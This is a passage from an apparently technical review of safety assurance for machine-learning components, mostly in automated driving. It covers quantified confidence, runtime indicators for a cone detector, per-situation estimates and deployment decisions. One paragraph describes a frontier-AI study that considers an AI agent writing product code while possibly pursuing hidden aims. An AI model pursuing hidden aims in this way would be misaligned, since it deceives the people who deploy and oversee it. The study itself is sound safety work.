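Bloomfield and Rushby calculate a probability only after that. Their example has three sub-claims, with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The table shows how much the probability depends on the relation between the sub-claims.

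| Relation between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | At least 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product of the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional confidences | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Highest confidence | 0.90 |
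| Independent checks of the same claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The doubt about the parent claim is 150 times as large in the first row as in the last, so a team that reports such a figure should state which row it used and why.

Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment of side claims also seems too pessimistic in one case. Testing gives 95% confidence that there is no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, and get 89.5%, which is less than for testing alone. But even if the methods overlapped completely, testing would still give 95% confidence. Weighting the two cases by 90% and 10% gives about 99%. The (0, 1, 0) setting in the seven-goal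 example can cause the same problem, because it also treats a failed premise as proof that the conclusion is false.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, apply Assurance 2.0 to decisions about deploying the most capable AI models. They worry that a safety case written quickly, or partly by AI, may look coherent even if nobody involved understands it. They therefore ask for a document that justifies the understanding behind the decision, and a statement in which the decision-maker claims to have understood enough. The statement is a small assurance case, with evidence that the person can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. In one trial, they applied the method to a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write its product code, although the agent might be pursuing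 hidden aims. They found that the method was workable and led them to change the system and the argument. They devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

### Graydon and Holloway's test

The main objection to quantifying confidence comes from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), they examined twelve techniques, almost all of which use Bayesian networks, Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory. The proposers had mostly supported these techniques with a single example that gave a plausible answer.

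Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example, then changed it and checked whether the new answer was still plausible. They found implausible answers for nine techniques. They could not do this for two others, which had no worked example, and they considered the last technique's example unsuitable for a fair variation. The table shows four of their changes.

| Change to the example | Confidence before | Confidence after |
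|---|---|---|
| The proof for one of 21 hazards turns out to be worthless | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Experience shows that one of the 21 hazards occurs far too often | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| A software test fails, contradicting a formal proof | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Assessors lose all trust in the list of hazards | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In each case an engineer should stop and investigate, but the calculated confidence hardly changes. The first two results come from a technique that averages over the hazards, so 20 good scores outweigh one bad one. The third comes from a technique based on subjective opinions. Fusing the proof with the failed test gives an almost even split, 0.49 for and 0.49 against, but the next step treats this claim and another as alternatives, as if either were enough to support the top claim. If the top claim needs both, as its wording ("all causes") suggests, multiplication would give a belief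 of about 0.41 instead of 0.90.

Graydon and Holloway also merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that confidence fell from 0.77 to 0.08, but they mistakenly divided the sum of the three remaining scores by 21 instead of 3. The technique's formula gives 0.56. That drop is still too large for a change of wording, so their criticism still holds, but is weaker.

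They conclude that nobody has shown these uses of the underlying theories of probability to be trustworthy enough for deciding whether to put a critical system into service. They do not claim that the theories themselves are wrong. They expect some proponents to reply that a technique can be accurate in general and fail only in unusual cases, and they answer that this may be true but would take experiments to show.

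### The replies

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the examples could not arise in Assurance 2.0. A worthless proof or a failed test is a defeater, which the team must resolve before anyone calculates a probability. Nor could anyone judge an argument sound while completely distrusting its list of hazards. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives this as one reason for choosing the approach.

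This answers the examples in the table well, but it relies on people to detect bad arguments before the numbers are used. How reliably people do this is a separate question. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different assessors reach similar results, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples but no study of this kind.

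They are less convincing about merged hazards. They consider the example contrived, because a sensible argument divides its risks naturally and confidence in the smaller parts would change accordingly. Their weighted average is probably the better protection. If each hazard is weighted by its risk, splitting one into ten parts with equal confidence doesn't change the average, although someone still has to estimate the risks.

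Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather. Such cases do not clearly support a general preference for words or numbers.

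Graydon and Holloway's review predates the seven-goal example, but their 21 hazards can be used to test it. If the top goal requires every hazard to be under control, multiplication turns a disbelief of 0.9 about one hazard into a disbelief of at least 0.9 about the whole set. But in the original example, where each hazard has a disbelief of only about 0.1, multiplication now gives a disbelief of 0.89 at the top. This is correct if the doubts are independent, since at least one of the 21 hazards is then likely to be uncontrolled, but it is far too pessimistic if all the doubts concern the same proof tool.

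### Shared evidence

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that multiplication, co-multiplication and cumulative fusion assume independent evidence, and that real arguments often violate this assumption. For example, several measurements may use the same dataset or model. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) says that the uncertainties about training data and about a network's ability to generalise combine "in a, well, uncertain manner".

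The danger of treating dependent evidence as independent is clearest in fusion. If a team enters the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) twice because two reports describe the same test, uncertainty falls from 0.10 to 0.05, although the second report adds no evidence. Herd and colleagues provide averaging fusion for dependent evidence, which would leave the opinion unchanged here. In most cases, the test sets partly overlap, and Herd and colleagues leave a systematic treatment of such cases to future work.

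### Why engineers rarely use these methods

The seven-goal argument has six support links, so a team needs twelve opinions for the warrants and another for the case where the assumption fails. Where records exist, the team can count how often a conclusion held when its premise did. It will rarely have such counts for false premises, because projects tend to fix or abandon a system whose evidence has failed. For false premises, Herd and colleagues recommend a cautious value with high disbelief, or expert judgement if there are no data.

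Real arguments can have thousands of steps. Graydon and Holloway note that one technique requires at least 51 diagram elements per piece of evidence, and that there is no trustworthy source for how strongly each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim.

Practitioners seem to share these concerns. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 of them and found that they mostly rely on peer review, checklists and searching for defeaters. They preferred qualitative methods and complained of extra work, poor guidance and results that were subjective and hard to interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby add that practitioners doubted whether a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". Nineteen interviews cannot show how common these views are in the industry, but the complaints match the problems in the published examples and suggest that a better formula alone would not persuade many engineers.

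### From ratings to opinions

A team that has already rated its argument by level and severity might want to convert the ratings into opinions instead of starting again, but no published conversion seems to exist. Herd and colleagues say that practitioners still need, among other things, an intuitive map between opinions and qualitative confidence levels.

Simpler scales already exist. In Cyra and Górski's technique, which Graydon and Holloway examined, assessors choose a verdict, from "rejectable" to "acceptable", and a degree of confidence in it. "Tolerable" counts as two thirds and "with high confidence" as three fifths. Multiplying them gives a belief of 0.4. The rest of the three fifths, 0.2, is disbelief, and the remaining 0.4 is uncertainty. Cyra and Górski then adjusted the scales using the answers of 31 master's students. When students assessed the same argument again, their answers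 typically differed by between 0.6 and 1.0 of a category, so even a well-chosen mapping from words to numbers would start from rather unstable ratings.

Burton and Herd's ratings are harder to convert because a mild rating can go with evidence against the claim, as with the rechecked KITTI labels. An assessor could map severity to a value for *u*, but would have to state separately how the rest divides between belief and disbelief.

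The map would also have to keep the range of answers that severe uncertainty allows. For the traffic-light camera, the missing tests in rain left the robustness score between 87.3% and 97.3%. The opinion (0.873, 0.027, 0.100) preserves this range exactly, because belief is the lower limit and belief plus uncertainty is the upper one. If the team reports only the expected probability, with the usual base rate of 0.5, the range is reduced to a single figure, 92.3%, which depends on a guess about how the camera performs in rain.

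Levels of uncertainty are the hardest part. An uncertainty of 0.1 could mean that the team needs more images or different kinds of images, and a single *u* does not distinguish the two. The team would have to keep a separate opinion for each level, or at least record where each part of *u* came from. It would also have to stop fusion from reducing doubts that several tests share. For example, two tests that both leave out flicker might each receive an uncertainty of 0.5 at level 4. Cumulative fusion would reduce this to 0.33, and fusing a dozen such tests would bring it below 0.08, although none of them included a flickering light.

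## A construction-cone detector whose rating changes in operation

Every rating and opinion discussed so far describes an argument as it stood when it was assessed. For a fenced robot cell, the assessment may stay accurate for years, because nothing new enters unless somebody lets it in. In an open context, the assessment can become outdated even if nobody changes the system.

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd give three ways a rating can change in operation: the environment changes, the operator gives the system a different task, or experience in service reveals something the developers had missed. For a construction-cone detector, these might be a new design of cone, a move from motorways to town streets, and the discovery that the detector overlooks fallen cones. Fallen cones were on the road from the start, so in that case the rating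 was always too generous, and the developers should ask what else they missed.

### Two loops

Burton and Herd propose a process with an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, during development, the team collects data, then trains, tests and improves the model. It also analyses which remaining weaknesses could cause the model to violate a safety requirement, and why. The team may then need to change the requirements, data or design and repeat the loop. If the evidence never becomes good enough, the team has to renegotiate the requirements with the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who might accept a weaker detector if they can add a second sensor. Once the argument is complete, the team rates its confidence in it. If the team has serious doubts, it returns to the loop. Otherwise, the model goes into service.

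The outer loop starts with what people learn in operation. Good experience may justify relaxing a restriction, such as a speed limit, but only after the team has repeated the assurance process. If experience contradicts an assumption, the operator may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until the team has built a new argument. The team also needs to check any update for side effects, because a change that improves one property can damage another. Waymo's school-bus failures began with a software release that made such a change.

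Waymo's freeway driving went through the outer loop twice in 2026, stopping in May, resuming in June with new software and stopping again in November. Burton and Herd do not specify how much contrary evidence should reopen an argument, or how fast. A company that decides this only after an incident will be tempted to explain the incident away, so it helps to set the measurements and limits beforehand.

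### Indicators tied to claims

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), usually called UL 4600, is a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires *safety performance indicators* (SPIs), which are measured quantities with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. The share of cones that a car fails to detect could be an SPI, with a threshold of, say, 5%, but how smoothly the car takes corners is not one unless a safety claim depends on it. The company has to choose each threshold itself, because the standard, as UL explains, sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk.

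*Lagging* indicators record harm or failures that have already happened, such as collisions or cars entering closed lanes. *Leading* indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe or a rise in low-confidence detections, give a warning beforehand. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also strongly recommends comparing the two kinds, so that a company can recalibrate a leading indicator that predicts badly.

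A claim is violated if its SPI crosses the threshold, but it can also be false while the SPI stays within its limits. A company also cannot attach an SPI to every claim in a large safety case. Ratiu and colleagues add that the warning may come too late for anyone to act, that engineers may not find the cause in time, or that restricting the cars may not be enough. They respond with *meta-SPIs*, which monitor the indicators. One of these is triggered when the system causes a loss without a warning from any indicator lower in the argument. If a car drives into a closed lane while its cone-detection figures look normal, either the cone indicator is measuring the wrong thing or the problem lies in a part of the argument that has no indicator.

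UL 4600 also requires a company to record which version of the system produced each measurement. This matters after an update because a year of good measurements from the old software is weak evidence about how the new software will perform.

In a purely qualitative argument, a safety performance indicator (SPI) can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged. A year without violations then adds nothing to the argument until somebody reviews it, and one violation has the same effect as a hundred. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues wanted SPIs that could gradually raise or lower confidence.

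### The cone detector at design time

The example is an assistance function that has to recognise construction sites on motorways. It uses the object detector YOLOv8 to find traffic cones in camera images. In the design-time test, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. Expressed as a subjective opinion, this result has a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001.

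The tiny uncertainty reflects only the number of cones, so Herd, Heinemann and colleagues add more to allow for doubts about the dataset. If a team raises the uncertainty to 0.10 and shrinks the other two numbers in proportion, the opinion becomes (0.86, 0.04, 0.10), which is what a test on 18 cones would have given.

The researchers then ran the detector in CARLA, a driving simulator. A monitor checks each frame and records a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the monitor turns the counts of clean frames and violations into an opinion about the indicator. Ten clean frames give (0.83, 0, 0.17), and nine clean frames with one violation give (0.75, 0.08, 0.17).

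### One window at a time

The update first uses cumulative fusion to add the new observations to those behind the existing opinion. It then applies a penalty using an operator called the *refuting challenger*. *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) introduced this operator to represent specific reasons for doubting a claim. It turns belief into disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged, whereas trust discounting, which reduced the traffic-sign classifier's recall, turns belief into uncertainty. The researchers chose to increase disbelief because a missed cone is evidence against the detector, not just a gap in the evidence for it.

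Herd, Heinemann and colleagues describe the operator in words. The simplest formula that fits their description uses *c*, the disbelief in the indicator's opinion for that window:

> *c* = violations ÷ (frames in the window + 2)
>
> new belief = (1 − *c*) × fused belief
>
> new disbelief = fused disbelief + *c* × fused belief

The table applies it to the opinion (0.86, 0.04, 0.10). Some rows do not add up to exactly one because of rounding.

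| Violations in ten frames | Opinion after fusion | Opinion after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.91, 0.03, 0.07) | (0.91, 0.03, 0.07) |
| 1 | (0.87, 0.06, 0.07) | (0.80, 0.13, 0.07) |
| 5 | (0.74, 0.19, 0.07) | (0.43, 0.50, 0.07) |
| 10 | (0.57, 0.36, 0.07) | (0.10, 0.84, 0.07) |

The row with one violation shows why fusion was not enough. Fusion alone would raise belief from 0.86 to 0.87 just after the detector had missed half the cones in view, because nine good frames outweigh one bad one. With the penalty, belief falls to 0.80, and two windows without violations bring it back above 0.86.

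### What the simulation showed

In the main demonstration, the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the indicator dropped, and with it belief in the claim, which recovered slowly once the detector was working properly again. The opinion was more certain but less favourable at the end of the run than at the start.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues report three further scenarios:

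- With repeated violations, an uncertain opinion with high belief became a more certain one with lower belief.
- On a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell.
- A short drive at night ended with some uncertainty left, because the monitor had gathered too little evidence.

These results show that the calculation behaves as its designers intended, but the researchers did not check the belief values against the detector's later performance, so the results don't establish that the values are right. A stronger test would check whether the detector misses more cones in windows that follow a low belief than in windows that follow a high one.

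The belief and disbelief values have several proposed uses. A fleet operator could call for human oversight when disbelief stays above a limit for a minimum number of observations, so that a brief anomaly does not stop the fleet. Engineers could run a new detector in *shadow mode*, where its output does not control the car, and collect more training images wherever belief falls.

### Why the rule is not Bayesian

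Ordinary Bayesian updating would add the counts, as fusion does, but Herd, Heinemann and colleagues deliberately depart from it. They argue that a violation calls for prompt action, whereas the absence of violations is weak evidence that builds up slowly. This asymmetry makes sense for an alarm, because reacting late to a failing detector usually does more harm than slowing down unnecessarily.

However, each violation removes a share of the belief, which has the odd effect that the same bad frame lowers belief more in a claim with a long record behind it. If the team had kept the original opinion based on 2,440 cones, one violation would have cut belief from 0.956 to 0.876. That drop is equivalent to evidence of about 196 failures, and the detector would have needed around 440 clean windows to make up for it, compared with two for the more uncertain opinion.

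The formula's long-run behaviour is more troubling, because any steady rate of violations, however low, drives belief towards zero. Each clean frame adds a fixed amount of support, but each violation removes a fixed fraction of all the support gathered so far, while the total amount of evidence keeps growing. If the detector starts from the original opinion and violates the threshold in one frame in every thousand, evenly spaced, belief falls to about 0.59 after 10,000 frames and 0.11 after 100,000, which is less than three hours of driving at ten frames a second. Simple counting would give 0.99 after 10,000 frames and above 0.99 after 100,000. The simulated drives were probably too short to show this decline.

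Gradually forgetting old evidence would prevent the collapse, because the total would stop growing. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest such discounting for indicators that rarely receive new data, and it seems at least as necessary for those that receive data all the time. Alternatively, a team could separate the alarm from the estimate. They would update the estimate in the ordinary Bayesian way, so that it remains a probability that people can check against events, and set a low threshold for action to reflect the harm of reacting late. This is less convenient than using one number for both purposes, but a manager could again read a belief of 0.6 as a probability, rather than as a sign that violations had occurred at some point.

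Certus, the method Diemert (2026) describes in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, avoids the false precision differently. Assessors express belief in phrases such as "very high", and can make the choice of phrase depend on an indicator. For example, a team might write that its belief in the cone detector is high while fewer than one frame in a thousand is a violation, and low otherwise. The rule is easy to read and cannot drift over time, but someone still has to justify the limit. Diemert evaluated the method with a series of analyses and one case study, so there is little experience of it in practice.

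### What the monitor counts

The cone monitor's threshold is much looser than the claim it is meant to check. A detector that found three out of every five cones in every frame would have a recall of 60%, far below the 95.66% in the design-time argument. Yet it would never miss half the cones in a frame, so every window would be clean and belief in the claim would rise towards one. Fusion also combines the design-time figure, which counts cones, with the runtime figure, which counts frames, as if they measured the same thing.

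Another problem is that the published procedure counts a frame with no cones in range as a success. If the rating starts at (0.86, 0.04, 0.10), driving for 1,000 frames without passing a cone would raise belief to more than 0.99. This is easy to fix by having the monitor leave such frames out, but the example shows how an indicator can raise confidence in a system without testing it.

The calculation also assumes that the windows are independent, but consecutive windows show the same stretch of road, often with the same cones behind the same lorry. The ten frames within a window are even more alike. If results in neighbouring frames had a correlation of 0.9, ten frames would provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent frames, and the uncertainty of a clean window would be 0.65 instead of 0.17.

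Dependence also exaggerates negative evidence. A lorry that hides the cones for ten frames is one event, but the monitor counts ten violations. The total penalty also depends on where the window begins. If the ten frames fill one window, the penalty removes 83% of the belief, but if they are split evenly across two windows, the two penalties together remove 66%. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues plan to model the correlation between windows in later work.

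The hardest assumption to carry over to a real road is that the number of cones present is known. A simulator stores the position of every cone, but a car has only what its sensors report, and the cones that matter here are the ones it missed. People can label recorded drives afterwards, but that takes far too long for an immediate penalty. A second sensor such as lidar can reveal cones that the camera missed, but not those that both missed. When the software detects a cone at 15 metres, it can also check whether it should have detected it sooner, since the cone was almost certainly there two seconds earlier. This check catches late detections but not the more dangerous case of cones that are never detected.

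A company would therefore have to use substitute measures on the road, and would need evidence of how each one relates to the true miss rate. Simulation can help because the company can measure both the substitute and the true miss rate there and see how closely they agree, at least for simulated cones.

### A separate estimate for each situation

The cone monitor keeps one opinion for all conditions. It combines evidence from night drives with evidence from sunny afternoons, so if most driving happens by day, the average can hide a weakness at night. CUBICS, published by Herd and colleagues in August 2026, avoids this by keeping separate records for different driving conditions. They call each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, a *situation*. They intend the method for data from shadow mode or from components whose errors other safeguards can catch.

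In the synthetic study, the method's estimates were close to the true failure rates in all eight situations, from calm, dry days to wet, windy nights. The table shows more of the results for people in the BDD100K driving images, with intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Situation | People | Found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 65.3% | 65–66% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% | 64–66% |
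| Rain, night | 375 | 58.1% | 53–63% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 22.7% | 10–44% |

The detector misses about 42% of people on rainy nights, compared with 35% on clear days, and there is enough data to be fairly sure of the difference. In fog, recall is much lower and much less certain. An engineer who saw only the overall figure, with its very narrow interval, would have no reason to investigate either weakness.

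Herd and colleagues suggest improving the model where recall is low and uncertainty is small, and collecting more data where recall looks adequate but uncertainty is large. They place fog in the second group. It seems to belong in both, because even the upper end of its interval, 44%, is far below the clear-day figure. Twenty-two people are too few to measure recall in fog but probably enough to show that it is poor, unless most of them appear in the same few images.

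Wrong weather labels could make the recall estimate for fog overconfident. Under Herd and colleagues' formulas, if 1% of the clear-day results were mislabelled as fog, the expected recall in fog would rise from 0.25 to 0.51. Its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, even though the estimate would be less accurate. This differs from the conclusion they draw from their experiment with wrong labels, which is that such errors make the estimates less distinct but not overconfident.

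### When the car is unsure of the weather

A car's exact situation is often uncertain in service, so CUBICS divides each observation among the possible situations. If the car estimates an 80% chance of rain and a detection fails, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. The synthetic study did not test this part because the weather was always known.

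Dividing observations like this blurs the estimates, and more data does not sharpen them. Suppose a detector fails 20% of the time in rain and 2% in dry weather, both are equally common, and the car is always 80% sure of the correct answer. The estimates then settle at:

> rain: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%
>
> dry: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

The detector looks safer in rain than it is, and the opinion grows more certain with every drive. This detector fails ten times as often in rain, so the failure is evidence that it was raining, but the method does not use that evidence. A full Bayesian calculation would, and it would assign more than 0.8 of the failure to the record for rain.

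CUBICS also weights all past evidence equally, so it has the opposite weakness to the cone monitor. Suppose a detector has failed in 1% of 10,000 observations in some situation, and an ageing camera then raises its failure rate to 10%. After another 1,000 observations, the estimate is only 1.8%. Herd and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose discounting old evidence. For now, a company might run both kinds of monitor, one to detect sudden problems and the other to measure long-term performance.

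### Dividing the inputs instead of the weather

Named conditions are not the only way to divide up the inputs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the input space of a classifier into small cells of similar inputs. The cells have to be small enough that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label. The probability that the classifier gets a random input wrong is then a weighted sum:

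> probability of an error = sum over all cells of (probability of the cell × share of its inputs that the classifier gets wrong)

The first factor comes from the *operational profile*, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. The second comes from robustness tests, which vary an input slightly and check whether the answer changes. Dong and colleagues ask what share of the variations is harmful and where the harmful ones lie, whereas most robustness researchers ask only whether one exists. Location matters because an error in a cell whose inputs never occur in practice does no damage.

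This way, nobody has to think of fog in advance, because unusual images fall into their own cells whether or not anyone has a name for them. But splitting each pixel of a 32 by 32 grey image into just "dark" and "light" already gives 2¹⁰²⁴ cells, a number with more than 300 digits. Anyone applying the method to camera images therefore has to test a sample of cells or work with a compressed description of the image, and both reintroduce assumptions. The operational profile is also an estimate, and it goes out of date as the environment changes. Dong and colleagues tried the method on benchmark datasets, a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle, and they recommend monitoring its key quantities in operation.

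### A network that reads the conditions

CUBICS learns from the successes and failures it observes. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, instead work out beforehand how conditions should affect confidence, and the system looks up the answer while the car drives. Their example is automated valet parking, in which a driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and it parks itself. The object detector has to recognise pedestrians in time for the car to stop.

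They start from the hazard and trace its possible causes in a fault tree, down to measurable conditions such as fog, lighting, road surface and speed. They turn the tree into a Bayesian network, with a table of probabilities for every event. Further parts of the network cover the other sources of uncertainty:

- For the data, a score shows how well the training images match the relevant scenarios.
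- For the model, they run the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measure how much its answers vary.
- For the tests, they compare the detector's output with the correct answers.

During the drive, the car feeds the current weather, road type and speed into the network, which returns a confidence value. The network can react to fog at once, before the detector has missed anybody. The cone monitor can react only after a violation, and CUBICS only if it has encountered fog before.

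That speed depends on knowledge from experts, who fill in most of the probability tables by hand at first, although observations and simulation results can refine them later. The score for the data is the number of times relevant scenarios appear, divided by the number of images. A dataset with 10,000 pictures of one relevant scenario and none of the others would therefore get a perfect score.

Rules learned from simulation need checking too. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used simulated drives to refine the limits of the operational design domain. In some lighting, the learned rules put the car outside its domain above about 44 kilometres an hour, but back inside above about 57 if the rain is not too heavy. Going faster should not make a car safer, so this result probably comes from the particular drives simulated or from how the rules were written down. In their CARLA demonstration, the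 network produces confidence values as the weather changes. They do not report whether the detector made more mistakes when confidence was low, so nobody can yet tell how good those values are.

### Too many situations, and those nobody listed

For all methods that grade confidence by situation, each added condition multiplies the number of situations. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations. The 24,650 people in the BDD100K study would average fewer than one per situation. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent tests without a failure, so doing this for every situation would take almost 1.8 billion tests. Herd and colleagues expect that in a realistic domain many situations would have hardly any data, and that the initial assumptions would then largely determine the estimates.

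They propose arranging the situations in a hierarchy or treating conditions separately. If a team assumes that each condition changes the failure rate by its own fixed amount, ten conditions with three values each need only 21 numbers. But this assumption excludes combinations that raise the failure rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. A low sun and a wet road may each be harmless alone but together produce glare that hides the cones. ISO's examples of triggering conditions often involve such combinations, so a team that treats conditions separately should at least test the pairs it has physical reasons to worry about.

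Coarser situations can instead hide where failures occur. "Clear, daytime" includes people in dark clothes in front of dark walls as well as people in yellow jackets, and failures may cluster in such groups without affecting the average much. Splitting the situation would reveal these clusters but leave less data for each part, so the team has to decide where a finer division is worthwhile.

Further splitting does not help with a condition that nobody has listed. Herd and colleagues state that their overall estimate assumes a complete list of situations and does not cover anything outside it. Even if the list is incomplete, more driving makes the estimate more certain. In Dow's terms, operational data steadily reduces uncertainty at level 2 and, where it fills known gaps, at level 3. It reduces level 4 uncertainty only if somebody notices that an observation does not fit.

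Companies can measure part of this. Statisticians estimate the chance of meeting something new from the number of things seen exactly once. If a team reviews 10,000 similar journeys and finds 30 kinds of condition that each occurred on only one journey, the chance that the next journey brings a kind the team has never seen is roughly 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. The figure does not show how dangerous the new condition will be. It also depends on people recognising unusual conditions in the recordings, because software that assigns every frame to one of eight situations cannot report a ninth.

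## Deciding whether a function can be deployed

A company that can estimate how often its cars will meet something new must still decide whether to deploy them, and the evidence it needs depends heavily on what the function does. A component that uses tyre noise to tell whether the road is dry and a system that drives through a city both use machine learning, but only the first has a safety argument that its developers call convincing.

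### A classifier that listens to the tyres

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2021) describes the tyre component, a joint project of Fraunhofer and the carmaker Porsche. Microphones in the wheel housings record road noise, which the component uses to determine in real time whether the road is dry. The car uses the result to adjust parts such as the suspension or the spoiler.

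In an earlier version, the car limited what a "dry" reading could change, so ordinary quality management was enough. The engineers then considered loosening those limits to get more benefit from the readings. Looser limits would make a wrong reading more dangerous and raise the requirement to ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four safety integrity levels in ISO 26262.

The component must not report "dry" when the road is not dry. The opposite mistake only makes the car more cautious than necessary, so "not dry" is the safe answer whenever there is doubt. The component combines samples from several microphones over several time steps before it reports "dry", and it reports "not dry" if the predictions conflict.

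The model is a form of *learning vector quantisation*, which classifies a sound by comparing it with typical examples called prototypes. In training, the program turns recordings into lists of numerical features and creates prototypes for "dry" and "not dry" that lie as far apart as possible. On the road, the rule is:

> report "dry" if the distance between *x* and *p* is at most *θ*

Here *x* holds the features of the current sound, *p* is the "dry" prototype and *θ* is a fixed threshold. A polynomial learned in training shifts *p* slightly to suit the current driving situation.

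This simplicity helped the argument in two ways. First, a prototype has the same form as a processed recording, so acoustic experts could check whether it resembled the sound of a dry road. Second, the rule cannot amplify small disturbances. If noise moves *x* by some amount, the distance between *x* and *p* changes by at most that amount, so a sound well outside the threshold stays "not dry". A deep neural network has no such simple bound. Burton and colleagues used the rule's smoothness to justify fewer road tests of factors that change gradually, such as tread depth.

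The team described the environment by listing what affects the sound: the tyres, the road surface and the medium that carries the sound. They broke these down into properties such as tyre pressure and rubber mixture. Even for this function, there were far too many combinations to test, so experts dropped combinations of properties that they had no reason to think would interact, and tested only the smallest and largest tyres. The team checked these decisions with road tests and refined its list whenever a result did not fit.

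The argument has gaps. The single "dry" prototype performs poorly on completely new road surfaces, and the polynomial sometimes moves the prototype towards the sounds of non-dry roads. Burton and colleagues did not settle how detailed the list of properties has to be or what statistical performance is good enough, and they recommend an outside assessment. They also publish no error rate, so the judgement that the argument is convincing rests mainly on the opinion of the people who built it. On Burton and Herd's scale, an assessor might rate the doubt at level 4 as fairly mild, because the main influences on tyre noise are physical and well known, but would have no published figure to rate at level 2.

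### When an argument is possible

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd attribute the convincing argument for the tyre component to its simple function and the choice of model. They end the article with a more general conclusion, which can be set out as a grid.

| | System well understood | System poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment and task well understood** | The easiest case, which they do not discuss separately (the tyre component is close to it) | A convincing argument might be possible, for instance for a neural network with a simple, well-defined task |
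| **Environment and task poorly understood** | Careful development and continuous assurance may eventually give enough confidence | A convincing argument is "not conceivable" with the methods of 2023 |

Urban driving with deep neural networks belongs in the bottom right cell, because developers fully understand neither the streets nor the networks. A developer can try to move a function up by restricting the streets and weather it operates in, or left by choosing a simpler model. A simpler model is rarely an option for cameras in traffic, where developers use deep networks because simpler models perform too badly. Most of the effort therefore has to go into restricting the environment.

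The grid sets no threshold for "well understood", and Burton and Herd call for better definitions of complexity. In a position paper from the same year, *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML*, they treat complexity as a matter of degree and add a third dimension, the training and test data. This is useful because a simple model with a simple task can still be unsafe if all its recordings come from one type of tyre.

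### Systematic task complexity

Burton and McDermid want regulators to consider how hard a task is to assure before they allow a system on the road. They use *systematic task complexity* to mean the difficulty of modelling everything that matters about a function and the situations in which it operates. They also interpret it as the amount of uncertainty developers should expect to remain. By this measure, reading speed-limit signs to warn the driver is less complex than recognising pedestrians for automated driving in cities.

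They list several aspects a regulator should examine. The next table applies them to the tyre component and urban driving. The answers are an interpretation.

| Question | Tyre component | Urban driving |
|---|---|---|
| Can people specify safe behaviour and tolerable risk? | Largely, in one sentence | Only in part |
| How unpredictable is the technology? | Similar sounds get similar results | Small changes to an image can alter the result |
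| Can engineers understand its behaviour, for instance after an incident? | Yes, by inspecting the prototype and the distance | Often only in part |
| Do suitable methods exist for assessing it? | Mostly, but without an agreed statistical target | Researchers still disagree about them |
| Can anyone monitor it in service? | With difficulty, since a wrong "dry" may have no visible effect | Fairly well, if the operator records every journey |

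Urban driving does better in the last row because a robotaxi company owns its cars and can study their recordings. A carmaker may never learn that a customer's car misjudged a damp road.

Burton and McDermid offer no score and expect any measure to be relative, so a regulator would compare a new function with one that people already understand. One of their reference cases is automated lane keeping in good weather on well-mapped roads. Assurance measures that have worked there might also suit an overtaking assistant of similar complexity. This approach seems workable for small steps, but a regulator would struggle to find a reference system for the first driverless taxi in a large city.

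### One hazardous event in ten million hours

A company could try to count failures instead of addressing the question of understanding. Burton and McDermid mention a target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, or one in 10 million hours, which they attribute to bodies such as the EU.

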